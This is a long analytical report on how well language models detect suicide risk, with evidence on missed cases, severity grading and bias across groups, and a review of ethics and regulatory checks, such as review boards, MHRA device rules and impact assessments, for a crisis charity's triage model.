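Models are better at noticing someone who writes about suicide openly than someone who hints at it. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 1,308 cases they built from psychological accounts of how people express suicidal thinking indirectly. All eight struggled to recognise it. Because the cases were constructed and the models are now old, the result is better evidence of where to look for missed cases than of how many a current model would miss.

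Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in more recent tests on Chinese group chats. When they masked words related to suicide, many models missed more cases, although a few, including DeepSeek-R1, still performed well. Models could therefore be more likely to miss a texter who avoids the word "suicide" out of shame or because they have learned that it sets off an alert.

Long conversations also cause missed cases. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 clinician-checked statements, some containing suicidal thoughts, at different depths in therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. They then asked 49 models and eight clinicians to pick out the suicidal ones.

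The clinicians' average F1 was 0.86 both for statements at the start and for those after 200 turns, while the models' scores fell with depth in every family. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns, so the decline is a smaller problem for the best models than it first appears. Repeating the instructions recovered most of the lost F1 in therapy transcripts, with a median gain of 0.12, but helped much less when the earlier conversation was adversarial. This matters more to the company than to the charity, because the charity will rank people by their opening messages.

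Results from live use are rarer. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians found three mentions of self-injury that had received no intervention, and no conversation showing suicide risk in which the chatbot had failed to offer crisis resources. Those three are 0.015% of the conversations, but most conversations contained nothing to detect. The researchers also give an estimate closer to a missed-case rate, 0.38%, which they call a lower bound. The results are encouraging, though most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes mental-health chatbots, and people who choose such a chatbot may disclose risk more plainly than users of a general one.

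### Telling severe from less severe

A detector can also misjudge how serious a case is. *Beyond the Flag* tests this with 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch. The psychiatrist Jungjin Kim graded each post on four levels based on the Columbia scale: a mention of suicide without personal risk, suicidal thoughts, behaviour such as researching a method, and an attempt or immediate danger.

The researchers compared OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers use to catch content that breaks their rules, with general language models given a clinically worded prompt. They also trained some simpler models on the posts. The table gives two scores. The first groups the upper two levels as high severity and the lower two as low. The second, macro F1, averages the F1 scores for the four levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

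| Method | F1, high against low severity | Macro F1, four levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation tool | 0.860 | 0.395 |
| Word-weighting model trained on the posts | 0.858 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, clinical prompt | 0.855 | 0.498 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, clinical prompt | 0.836 | 0.562 |
| Claude Fable 5, clinical prompt | 0.773 | 0.520 |

The moderation tool distinguished high from low severity well but was poor at grading severity more finely. It put 69 of the 123 third-level posts in the top level, along with 21 of the 54 posts that expressed only suicidal thoughts. A crisis service that relied on it would have a long list of posts marked as emergencies and no good way to prioritise them.

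The 0.860 is also less impressive than it looks, because about 65% of the posts were high severity and a program that gave every post that label would score 0.79. Every post came from a suicide forum, so the test contains no everyday requests and can't show how the tool would do on a general chat product. On a second set of 405 short sentences, some with no reference to suicide, the tool scored between 0.40 and 0.43. Labelling every sentence high severity would have scored 0.50.

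The clinical prompt's lead on the four levels, 0.562 against 0.395, is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence for it has three weaknesses. Kim graded all 516 posts, and two other psychiatrists checked only 20 of them. Kim also wrote the prompt, though before grading anything, so a model that follows it may score higher simply because the prompt reflects Kim's own judgement. The work comes from Wondi AI, a company in the field with an interest in showing that general moderation tools fall short. The researchers describe most of these limits themselves.

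They also never tested the same models with a plain prompt. The three clinical prompts they tried on Gemini differed by only about 0.02 in macro F1. The evidence therefore supports using a prompted model rather than a moderation tool for grading, but it doesn't show how much the clinical wording contributes.

In a separate 2026 study, as summarised in *Beyond the Flag*, Kalinich and colleagues compared 127 models with downloadable weights on tasks that included detecting suicidal thoughts in synthetic text reviewed by psychiatrists. Newer and larger models did better, but extra training on mental-health or medical material brought no reliable gain. The two studies don't conflict, because Kalinich and colleagues tested whether models could detect suicidal thoughts, while the four-level test measures how well they judge the seriousness of those thoughts. Their sample also included very small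 models, where size would matter most.

The charity therefore shouldn't trust a model more because it is sold as a mental-health specialist. The team should compare its own classifier with a prompted general model. Llama 3.3 is a reasonable candidate because the university could run it without sending chats to an outside company. More elaborate prompting doesn't always help. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before answering improved its results on the short sentences but lowered its macro F1 on the forum posts to 0.435. Crisis texts may resemble either, so the team has to test prompts with and without reasoning on its own chats.

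### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

An overall sensitivity of 0.85 could mean 0.90 for most texters and 0.50 for a minority. Even if sensitivity is 0.85 for every group, the results can be unequal. Suppose 20% of one group's conversations come from people at risk and 5% of another's. With a specificity of 0.95 for both, 81% of the flags in the first group would be right, against 47% in the second. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved around 2016 that an imperfect predictor can't equalise all of these measures when base rates differ, so a team has to decide which inequality it is trying to avoid. For a crisis line, I would put equal sensitivity first, since the worst outcome is to overlook one group's emergencies more often than another's.

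In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021), Carlos Aguirre, Keith Harrigian and Mark Dredze trained depression classifiers on existing Twitter datasets and compared the results by gender and by race or ethnicity. Performance differed for under-represented groups, and the make-up of the data did not fully explain the gaps. The exact gaps are uncertain because software inferred the users' gender and race and probably put some people in the wrong group.

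In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Sunny Rai and colleagues compared the Facebook posts of 868 matched Black and White Americans who had also filled in a depression questionnaire. Among White participants, those with more severe depression used "I" and related words more often, a pattern psychologists had long treated as a general sign of depression. There was no such link among Black participants. Models predicted severity fairly well for White participants but poorly for Black participants, even when trained only on Black participants' posts.

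That last result weakens the case for the usual remedy of collecting more data from the group the model serves badly. More data might still help, because the sample was small by machine-learning standards. But Black participants may have expressed depression less in public posts, or the questionnaire may have captured their depression less well, and in either case more of the same data would not close the gap. The study concerned depression rather than suicide risk, and people who text a crisis line are asking for help directly, so the gap could be smaller there, though nobody should assume it is.

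Dialect can cause false alarms too. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained to detect offensive language were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. School monitoring software looks for threats and abuse as well as self-harm, so a similar bias there would wrongly flag more Black students. O'Daffer and Bloss raise this risk for marginalised students generally. They add that students whose only device belongs to the school are monitored more, so poorer students would face more false alarms even from an unbiased model.

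Tests of large language models for bias have had mixed results. Yuqing Wang and colleagues (2024) ran ten models on eight mental-health datasets and looked for bias across seven social factors, such as gender and race. GPT-4 had the best balance of performance and fairness, and prompts that drew attention to fairness reduced the bias. In 2025 Ayoub Bouguettaya and colleagues gave four models ten invented psychiatric cases, with the patient's race stated, implied or left out. The diagnoses barely changed, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the patient was African American, so checking only the diagnoses would have revealed little bias.

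For other languages, *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) evaluates seven models on eight depression and suicide datasets and on machine-translated versions of them. Comparing F1 between languages is risky because each dataset has its own source, labelling rules and share of cases, so a Spanish score below an English one might reflect harder posts. Comparing scores on posts and their translations is fairer because the labels stay the same, but a drop may come from bad translation. The cleanest test would have bilingual clinicians write equivalent messages in each language. The clinical prompts in *Beyond the Flag* have not been tested this way, as all its posts are in English.

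### Moving a model to another platform

A model can also fail because the new users write differently from the people in its training data. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (2020), Keith Harrigian, Carlos Aguirre and Mark Dredze trained depression classifiers on data from one social media platform and found that they performed substantially worse on another. They also found that the way researchers build the datasets can inflate scores on the original platform. For example, if the posts by people with depression come from a different period than the comparison posts, a model can learn to tell the two groups apart by the news of the day instead of by signs of depression.

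The drop resembles the one in the 2019 schizophrenia study, where the labels were the main suspected cause. In Harrigian's experiments, both platforms had similar kinds of labels, so differences in users, wording and topics are a more likely cause.

The charity's project makes two such moves. It trains the model mostly on forum posts, then uses it to rank counselling chats, where people write shorter, fragmented messages in reply to a counsellor's questions. The company would then use the model on people looking for recipes. In the worked example, sensitivity and specificity stayed at 0.85 and 0.95 after the move, but the predictive value still fell to 1.7%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would probably fall too. People would rarely write "this spreadsheet makes me want to die" in a suicide forum, so the model has had little chance to learn that the phrase is usually harmless.

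### Checking the charity's model

The team's first problem is that its test would be too small. Even if the team used all 300 chats for testing, only about 44 would be above low risk. If the model caught 37 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 84%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. If one texter in ten belonged to a particular minority, the test would include about four at-risk people from that group. A single miss would then change the group's measured sensitivity by about 25 percentage points, so the test can't show that the model treats groups equally.

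A silent trial would give better numbers. With the ethics review board's approval, the model would score live conversations while counsellors worked through the queue as usual, without seeing the scores. The counsellors would grade each chat by the most serious risk at any point, and the team would compare those grades with the model's scores. In 10,000 conversations, about 1,000 people would be at risk. A group that made up 8% of them would contribute 80 people, enough to estimate the model's sensitivity for that group to within about eight percentage points either way. The charity can ask texters an optional question about age, ethnicity and first language after the chat, when it no longer delays help.

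Some groups will still be too small to measure. For these, the team can pay people who share the group's dialect or first language to write invented messages at each level of the Columbia scale, along with standard English versions that mean the same thing, and check whether the model scores the two versions differently. Some messages should never mention suicide by name, because the model is most likely to miss those.

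The team should agree in advance what result would stop the project. A reasonable rule would require the ranking to put more at-risk texters near the front of the queue than the charity's present order of arrival does, without making any group large enough to measure wait longer than it does now. The charity should then publish the counts of missed cases and false alarms, along with the base rate. A company that asked for the model would then see that 65% of flags being right at a crisis line doesn't mean 65% would be right among its own users.

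## Flowcharts, checklists and review boards before deployment

Error counts show how often the charity's model is wrong, but somebody with the authority to say no still has to decide whether to switch it on. Researchers, regulators and professional bodies have written several kinds of tool for this decision. A flowchart uses yes-or-no questions to direct a project to an outcome or to another body. A checklist lists the things a team confirms it has done. A question toolkit contains open questions, which are useful because of the reasoning people do to answer them. A review board is a group of people who can refuse to let a project go ahead. Without one, a team can complete a checklist honestly, find a serious problem and deploy the model anyway.

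### The US charts on research with people

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the US health department, publishes 14 charts for people who need to know whether a project requires a board. A researcher who follows OHRP's *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts* starts with these questions:

1. Is the project a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge? If not, it isn't research and the rules don't apply.
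2. Does it belong to an excluded category, such as journalism or public health surveillance? If so, the rules don't apply either.
3. Are the people in the data human subjects? If the researcher neither interacts with them nor handles identifiable private information about them, the project leaves the chart here.
4. Does the health department conduct or support the research? If not, its regulations don't cover the project, though the university may follow them anyway.

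A study of the 20,000 forum posts passes the first two questions and probably exits the chart at the third, since many review boards don't count open posts as private. The questions up to that point cover purpose, category, contact and privacy, but not what the model will do, how often it will be wrong or whether the authors would object. "Not human-subjects research" means only that one regulation doesn't apply, but it is easy to mistake for ethical approval. A researcher who does count the authors as human subjects moves on to a later chart, where the exemption for public information may still apply.

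The counselling chats are private, so they remain within the scope of review. The exemption for records stored without identities doesn't apply, because it bars researchers from contacting anyone and this project asks texters for consent. OHRP also says that a study mixing exempt and non-exempt activities is not exempt. The board will therefore see everything if the team submits the posts, the chats and the silent trial as one project, but the posts may get no review if the team submits them separately.

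The company's plan falls outside the regulation at the charts' first question, because a business that switches on a detector to run its product isn't trying to produce generalisable knowledge. The charity's small study therefore goes to a review board, while the company's product, with a million conversations, does not. The charts are accurate about the regulation, but HHS warns that they are generalisations and leave out what other bodies require.

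### A chart for quoting tweets

Matthew Williams, Pete Burnap and Luke Sloan drew a flowchart in 2017 for the narrower decision of whether to quote someone's tweet in a publication. The researcher considers who wrote the tweet and what it is about. If the author is an ordinary user and the content is harmless, opt-out consent may be enough. The researcher writes to the author, allows two weeks to a month for a reply, and repeats the request if none comes. If the account has been inactive for three to six months, the researcher should not quote the tweet, because the author has probably not seen the request.

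Quoting vulnerable authors or sensitive content requires opt-in consent, and Williams and colleagues count mental-health problems and suicidal feelings as sensitive. A post from a suicide forum can therefore need no consent under the US charts but still need its author's explicit agreement before anyone quotes it.

In their survey of Twitter users, just under 80% expected researchers to ask before publishing their tweets, and more than 90% wanted anonymity. Only 16% were quite or very concerned about university research on tweets, compared with 51% for commercial use. That gap is a good reason to decide on the charity's project and the company's separately.

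The chart doesn't help a team decide whether to train a model, because Williams and colleagues accept collecting tweets without consent if researchers report only aggregate results. The researcher also has to judge from a profile and some posts whether the author is vulnerable, and people who hide an illness will look like users without one.

### When software counts as a medical device

In the UK, some mental-health software is legally a medical device. To qualify, it must have a medical purpose and do enough with the data, according to *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) last revised in July 2026.

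Software has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task and targets a clinical condition or symptom. The agency's examples of tasks include triage, screening, raising alarms and setting priorities, and its examples of targets include crisis risk. A model that ranks people by suicide risk meets both conditions.

For the second test, the agency divides what software does into seven kinds of computing task. Four count as low functionality:

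- storing information unchanged
- passing it on without changing or prioritising it
- showing fixed content that the user chooses
- doing a calculation that a typical user could easily check

Interactive or personalised output, calculations that are hard to check, and any use of AI count as high functionality. Software with a medical purpose and high functionality is likely to be a medical device.

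Two of the agency's examples are close to the charity's project. In the first, an app passes messages to a coach, who replies to every user within 24 hours. This is low functionality. In the second, an algorithm assesses users' answers and gives the coach a list of people at high risk. This is high functionality because the coach has too many users to check every result. The charity would move from the first example to the second as soon as it used the model's ranking instead of order of arrival. Replacing the language model with a simple word-weighting formula probably wouldn't change this, since a counsellor couldn't easily check that either.

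The device's risk class comes next, because it determines who checks the device. In Great Britain, the maker of a class I device certifies it and registers it with the agency, while devices in class IIa and above need approval from an independent body. Software belongs in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", which the agency takes to include software whose estimates professionals rely on as decisive information for triage. A maker who says that staff don't rely on the output that way needs evidence before launch and has to keep monitoring afterwards. Counsellors will rely on the charity's ranking, since its purpose is to change the order in which they answer. A suicide-risk grade may not amount to a diagnosis, but I would plan for class IIa.

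Northern Ireland follows EU rules, which put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class III, the strictest class, if those decisions could cause death. Read literally, the rules put software that ranks suicide risk in this class. Many app stores treat the UK as one market, so an app sold through them has to satisfy both the EU rules and Great Britain's.

The guidance covers products placed on the UK market, so it might not cover a tool that the charity runs only for its own service. The team should check this with MHRA, which takes questions about specific products and publishes a form on which makers describe a tool's purpose, users, possible harms and functions.

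The company might claim that its detector is a safety feature with no medical purpose. To judge a product's purpose, the agency looks at labelling, advertising and technical documents, and says that monitoring how people use the product can also help establish it. In one of its examples, a maker's website describes an app as support for well-being, while its social media posts suggest that the app reduces the risk of depression. The maker has to comply with device regulations or remove the claims. A company that advertises its ability to spot suicidal users would therefore struggle to deny a medical purpose, though one that uses the same detector without advertising it might never be asked about it.

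Device rules cover safety and performance, so a ranking model could meet them even if its makers had trained it on people's chats without their consent.

### What a board can refuse

US review boards can approve a study, require changes or turn it down, according to Kutztown University's *Review of Research*. Studies with minimal risk often take a faster route, in which one or more experienced members decide for the whole board. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), these reviewers can't refuse a study; only the full board can. This protects researchers from a single hostile reviewer, but it also means that a reviewer who thinks a study should be refused has to send it to the full board, which makes more work for colleagues than approving it would.

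The larger problem for deployment is that, under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. The rule has a sensible purpose, which is to stop boards from blocking research because their members dislike its political consequences. But a board could also read it as excluding the company's later use of the model, when most of the false alarms would occur. Boards outside the US don't have to follow this rule.

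Boards may also stop reviewing a study too early. Under the revised US rules, a study that has reached data analysis needs no continuing review unless the board decides otherwise, and a finished model leaves the university after that point.

The charity's team can solve much of this in its application. The protocol should state that only the charity may use the model, that live use begins only after the silent trial, and that giving the model to anyone else requires a new application. The board can then enforce these written conditions without having to speculate about distant effects. The risks to texters during the trial are ordinary research risks, which the board can weigh in any case.

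The OHRP charts also say that a board may waive consent in some circumstances, but not for people who refused broad consent to storage and later research. The charity's consent page asks for something narrower, so the rule may not strictly apply, but the team should still follow its principle. If the team later asks for a waiver to use more of the 3,000 past chats, it should leave out everyone who pressed "no".

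### ELLIPS and its open questions

Rocca and colleagues argued that choosing what to predict is an ethical decision, and they built their toolkit, ELLIPS, around seven principles. Autonomy, beneficence and justice come from the Belmont Report, and the other four come from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Responsible scientific inference means weighing the consequences of being wrong, and credit allocation means using and acknowledging relevant knowledge, including psychiatry's. Transparency means that others can check the work, and social responsibility means considering the work's effects on society and explaining it to the public.

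They turn the principles into questions for six stages of a project. The table gives one shortened question from each stage, with the answer for the charity's model.

| Stage | Question | Answer for the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Will the prediction support a professional's judgement or replace it? | It supports a counsellor's choice of whom to answer first |
| Training data | How does the team handle a conflict between the text's original purpose and its new use? | Notice and opt-out for the posts, consent for the chats |
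| Model architecture | Can the model show its confidence, or which words led to a decision? | Possibly, but counsellors will see only the ranking |
| Evaluation | Where is the model likely to be unreliable, so that the team can discourage its use there? | Hints that avoid the word "suicide", and general chat products |
| Model and data availability | How can the team share its work without enabling harmful uses? | No public release |
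| Mode of deployment | How will people learn how the model works and where it falls short? | Not settled |

Two of these answers reveal gaps in the plan. The team hides the scores to protect the people in the training data, but a counsellor who sees only a position in a queue can't tell a confident ranking from a guess. A reasonable compromise is to show three broad bands and mark the cases where the model's confidence is low. This reveals slightly more about the training data, but only to the charity's own staff. The other gap is that nobody has planned to tell new texters that software ranks the queue. The consent page went only to people who had used the service before. One sentence in the charity's automatic first reply, with a link to more information, would be enough to tell them.

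Rocca and colleagues demonstrate the toolkit on research into language markers of autism. Most of these studies train a model to separate autistic people from people with no developmental condition, and justify this by the need for earlier diagnosis. Rocca and colleagues object that nobody has shown the benefits of earlier diagnosis, and that clinicians have to choose between several conditions that often occur together. They suggest instead inferring states such as anxiety or loss of attention from someone's voice, turn-taking and speech. They also recommend asking autistic people which prediction targets would help them and which could cause harm, since an employer could use a model that predicts a diagnosis to screen job applicants.

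The next issue in the case is unrepresentative data. White middle-class boys and men are more likely to have a diagnosis and to join studies, and researchers often exclude multilingual speakers to keep their samples uniform. A model trained on such a sample will probably work worse for everyone else. Rocca and colleagues want teams to ask clinicians and communities how a wrong assessment would harm each group, and to plan the error analysis around the answers.

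The autism case shows the toolkit at its most useful, at the start of a project, when the target is still easy to change. But Rocca and colleagues fairly call it a starting point, since they did not take a real model through all six stages and set no minimum standard for an answer. A team could reply "we have not considered this" to every question and still release its model.

### Checklists and test suites

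Francis Shen and colleagues published an ethics checklist for digital research in psychiatry in 2022, after a workshop with experts from several fields. It has 20 questions in six areas: consent; equity, diversity and access; privacy and partnerships; regulation and law; returning results to participants; and duties to warn or report. Shen and colleagues want researchers to give reasons for their design choices and consult people outside the team, rather than follow one correct design. They also expect a written procedure for responding to information that calls for action, such as a participant's suicidal statement.

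That last item matters immediately for the charity's project. Four annotators will spend months reading posts from a suicide forum. Most posts will be old, but one may have been written yesterday and include a plan and a date. The team has promised not to identify or contact anyone. It could tell the forum's moderators about the post, or it could decide never to act and say so in its public notice. Either is defensible, but an annotator shouldn't have to choose alone while reading the post.

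The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on language models, requires authors to complete its Responsible NLP checklist when they submit a paper. They answer yes, no or not applicable, and point to the relevant section or explain the answer. The questions cover limitations, the licences of data and models, whether and how authors obtained consent from the people in the data, the removal of personal information, annotators' pay, and approval by an ethics board. Because it is mandatory, the checklist reaches teams that would never look for a toolkit. But authors complete it after the work is finished, when a "no" on consent can no longer change how they collected the data, and it doesn't reach companies that publish nothing.

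READI, which Elizabeth Stade and colleagues published in 2025, is a framework for judging whether an AI application for mental health is ready for clinical use. It has six components: safety, privacy and confidentiality, equity, effectiveness, engagement, and implementation. Each comes with goals, criteria, questions and a list of what developers should report. Engagement and implementation go beyond the research checklists, because an accurate tool can still fail if patients stop using it or it doesn't fit a clinic's working day. For the charity, this means checking whether counsellors follow the ranking when the service is busy, because a model they ignore adds risk without benefit.

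The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group that includes health systems and technology companies, has gone furthest in specifying measurable tests. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* lists tests for generative AI wellness applications for adults, with a stage of use, intended user and benchmark for each. Most of the tests are better suited to a chatbot than to a model that ranks a queue, and CHAI warns developers to revalidate any test they move to a new setting.

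The benchmarks are often missing or weak. CHAI reports no general pass mark for a safety score in which experts rate replies from 1 to 10, and tells developers to set their own in advance. For MindEval, a test of simulated therapy conversations from the company Sword Health, CHAI suggests reviewing any model that scores below 4 out of 6. No model in the published results scored above 4, though newer models may do better. A threshold that a developer chooses is still useful if someone outside the company sees it before the results come in.

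CHAI also lists a crisis filter from Verily, a health technology company. On simulated messages, its sensitivity was 0.990 and its specificity 0.992. On outside data, sensitivity stayed at 0.982 but specificity fell to 0.859. At the 0.1% base rate assumed for the general chat product, that specificity would produce about 141,000 false alarms per million conversations, and fewer than 1% of flags would be right. CHAI advises developers to put sensitivity first and watch the number of false alarms. That advice is good when a flag leads to a helpful message, but not when it leads to a phone call to someone's family. The simulated messages may have been unusually clear, since the clinicians who labelled them agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99.

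According to CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development*, the list comes from a review of English-language literature and suggestions from working group members. The reviewers judged studies by relevance, without a formal checklist for bias. Several of the tests come from companies that sell health products or services. Those companies often know the practical problems best, but a buyer should avoid relying on a test that the seller designed.

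| Tool | Who uses it | When | After a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPS | Researchers who build models | From the choice of target onwards | The team decides |
| Shen and colleagues' checklist | Psychiatric research teams | While designing a study | The team decides, and a board may ask to see the answers |
| ACL checklist | Authors of papers | At submission | Reviewers can object to the paper |
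| READI | Developers and services considering a tool | Before and after clinical use begins | The service can decline the tool |
| CHAI framework | Developers and organisations that adopt their products | Before and after release | The developer reviews the product, or the buyer chooses another |

### Data protection impact assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to assess the effects of data processing before it starts if the processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The UK kept this requirement after leaving the EU. Large-scale use of health data always needs an assessment, as does extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. For less obvious cases, European data protection authorities have published nine warning signs, and a project with two of them usually needs an assessment.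 The charity's project has at least four, since it scores people, uses sensitive data, concerns vulnerable people and applies new technology.

The assessment has four parts:

1. a description of the processing and its purposes
2. a judgement on whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
3. an assessment of the risks to the people whose data the organisation uses
4. the measures it will take against those risks

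The organisation must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and should ask the people affected for their views where appropriate. If a high risk remains that it can't reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to reply, can extend this in complex cases, and can forbid the processing. The organisation must review the assessment when the risks change, as they would if the model moved to another service.

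For the charity, proportionality depends on how much the ranking shortens the wait for people in danger, compared with the intrusion on everyone else whose messages are scored. The texters already write to a counsellor who will read every word and judge the risk, so the software adds a fairly small intrusion. Nobody reads most conversations on the company's product. Scoring all of them would create new health estimates for a million conversations to find the 1,000 from people at risk.

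The impact assessment is the only tool here that would apply to the university, the charity and the company, wherever the GDPR covers them. Its weakness is that the organisation itself decides how high the remaining risk is, and doesn't have to publish the result. A company that rates its detector as moderate risk never has to consult the authority. The charity should publish a summary of its assessment, and should require the same from any company that wants the model.

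### One sequence with places to stop

No single tool covers the whole project, but the team can combine several. Each step below has a condition that stops the project, and the team should write these conditions down before it knows any results. Several steps can run at the same time.

| Step | Stop if | Charity | General chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose, with ELLIPS | nobody can name who will act on a flag and what they will do, or a simpler method works as well | Probably passes: a counsellor on shift replies sooner | Fails as proposed: nobody is waiting to reply |
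| 2. Submit the posts, chats and trial to a board as one project | the board refuses | Probably passes, with conditions | No board is required |
| 3. Plan for people found in danger during the research, with Shen and colleagues' checklist | no clinician is on call while annotators read | Passes if the charity provides one | Needs its own plan for staff who review flags |
| 4. Assess the data protection impact | a high risk remains and the authority has not cleared it | Probably passes | Doubtful, because it scores every user |
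| 5. Settle the medical-device question | the team has no written answer, or no certificate where it needs one | Open | Open |
| 6. Run the silent trial | at-risk texters don't move forward compared with order of arrival, or any measurable group waits longer | Unknown until the trial | Needs a separate trial among its own users |
| 7. Ask a panel for a final decision | the panel says no | Open | Fails unless the purpose changes |

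The simpler method in the first step is worth testing. The charity could ask each texter at the start whether they are thinking about suicide now, using a question from the Columbia scale, and move those who say yes to the front of the queue. A counsellor could check that rule at a glance, so it might count as low functionality and avoid the device rules. Some people would not answer honestly, and others would ignore the question. But if the question identifies nearly as many at-risk texters as the model does, the charity should use it instead, and would then need no forum posts.

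In the final step, the charity's trustees should agree in advance to accept a refusal from the review panel. The panel needs a night-shift counsellor, people who have used the service, a clinician from outside the project and the data protection officer. The project's leader should not have a vote. The panel's approval should last one year. The team has promised to rebuild the model annually without the chats of people who withdraw, and the MHRA expects device makers to review every product change, so each rebuild is a natural time for the panel to decide again.

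A small charity could reasonably object that all this takes too long. People in danger wait behind routine messages while the team fills in forms, a real harm that the forms don't record. Most of the steps should take weeks, and the silent trial can collect data while the team waits for an answer about the device rules. Certification is the step most likely to end the project, because independent approval can cost more than a small charity can raise. The charity could then look for an established manufacturer willing to take legal responsibility for the model, or settle for the simple question. It should not avoid certification by telling the regulator that counsellors don't rely on the ranking.

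The company's plan would fail even with a more accurate model, because it has no counsellor to receive a flag and its users have not asked for help. Nearly all its flags would also be false alarms. The company is not legally required to put the plan before a research board, so the charity has to refuse it. The charity can do so because it and the university control the model.

A narrower proposal might pass, such as one where the company's chatbot only offers a crisis line's number when the detector flags a conversation, with no message to staff, relatives or police. The first step would then have an answer, since the software itself acts. The company would still need its own impact assessment and trial, and the charity's conditions for sharing a model would still apply.

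The company's main problem may be how its chatbot responds to risk rather than whether it detects it. CHAI also lists VERA-MH, an open test from Spring Health that uses simulated conversations to examine how chatbots handle suicide risk. In its published results, most chatbots scored well at noticing possible risk but markedly lower at asking follow-up questions to confirm it and at guiding the person to human help. A company with those results would gain more from improving its chatbot's replies than from adding the charity's classifier. The charity should ask to see the company's VERA-MH results before it discusses a licence.

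## Whether ethics reporting and review change practice

A team following the seven review steps proposed for the charity would write many documents. Most of the evidence on whether such documents change what researchers do comes from counting disclosures in their papers, with a little more from interviews and one small experiment.

### What 129 studies disclosed

Ajmani and colleagues reviewed 129 peer-reviewed studies, published from 2013 to 2022, that predicted mental illness from social media. They took 75 from an earlier review and found the rest by extending its search to later years. Three of the researchers recorded whether each paper mentioned any of 13 ethical issues. They coded ten papers together and divided up the others, so most papers had only one coder.

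| Group | What the paper mentioned | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| People | Whether the data were public or private | 71% |
| People | Whether researchers interacted with the authors | 53% |
| People | An ethics board | 39% |
| People | Consent | 24% |
| People | Payment to participants | 9% |
| People | A plan to tell authors or their communities the results | 8% |
| Data | Who was included or left out | 96% |
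| Data | Changes to personal details in quotes and examples | 81% |
| Data | De-identification | 33% |
| Data | Rules for sharing data or models | 33% |
| Data | Storage | 9% |
| Impact | Possible harms | 50% |
| Impact | A separate section on ethics | 47% |

The average paper mentioned between five and six of the 13. Ajmani and colleagues gave a passing remark the same credit as several careful paragraphs, because they wanted to measure openness and chose not to judge the reasoning. One paper's "Ethical Considerations" section stated only that the data and methods were public and raised no ethical issues.

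The 24% figure for consent includes papers that explained why the researchers had not asked for it, so fewer than 24% of papers reported asking anyone. Likewise, the 39% figure for ethics boards includes papers that said the team had not sought approval.

Some of the figures may also be too low, since a team can store its data on an encrypted server without mentioning it. Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what researchers did, and think unreported good practice is more likely in data handling than in dealings with people. That seems right, because a team that had persuaded thousands of strangers to consent would be unlikely to leave that out.

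The charity's team could mention all 13 matters in its paper, and so could a team that planned to sell the same model to the chat company.

### Which disclosures spread

The average paper covered 5.33 items in 2013 and 6.83 in 2021 and 2022. Ajmani and colleagues calculate that the average paper would cover three quarters of the items by 2031 if the trend continued. That date depends heavily on the starting year. They measured growth from 2014, when papers averaged only about four items, judging by their growth rate. Measured from 2013, growth is less than half as fast, and the average paper would reach three quarters in about 2040.

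The trend also varied widely between items. The share of papers that mentioned rules for sharing data went from 11% in 2013 to 83% in 2022, while the share that mentioned consent went from 15% to 8%. The 129 papers average about 13 a year, so the 8% may be one paper. It's safer to conclude that papers never routinely discussed consent than that discussion of it declined.

Ajmani and colleagues propose that a disclosure spreads when it also helps other researchers repeat the experiment. Researchers need to know whose posts went into a training set to rebuild it, but they can rerun a classifier without knowing whether those people consented. Only 9% of papers mention data storage, which fits this explanation because storage details, though technical, don't help anyone repeat the work. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and pressure from journals to make data available could produce the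 same pattern.

If the hypothesis is correct, researchers should report consent as part of their sampling method. The charity's team has good reason to do this anyway, because the response rate affects both the ethics of the study and how far anyone can trust the model.

Poor practices also spread from one paper to another. The claim that asking for consent could be coercive first appeared in the reviewed papers in 2015 and was still being made in 2022. In 47 of the 129 studies, researchers used datasets that others had collected, and many cited the source without explaining how they themselves stored, changed or shared the text.

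In one encouraging exception, Marcel Trotzek and colleagues noticed a flaw in eRisk, a popular series of datasets for detecting mental illness early. The comparison group consisted of people who had posted shortly before the organisers collected the data, so a model could use the dates to tell the groups apart. Trotzek's team removed the dates from its own models, explained the problem in its paper and sent a detailed analysis to the organisers, who could correct the flaw.

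### Who checks the results

Arnaout and colleagues studied how researchers test mental-health tools. In November 2025 they searched the titles and abstracts of five years of papers in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing research, for terms such as "mental health" and "therapy". They dropped 17 papers that mentioned the subject only in passing, which left 135. A postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student coded these. Both read half of the papers. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.67, and the postdoc settled the disagreements.

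In half of the papers, the researchers relied only on standard technical scores such as F1. In 52%, no person judged the output, and 29% of the papers with human judges used no mental-health experts. Thirty-six percent did not discuss the limitations of the evaluation.

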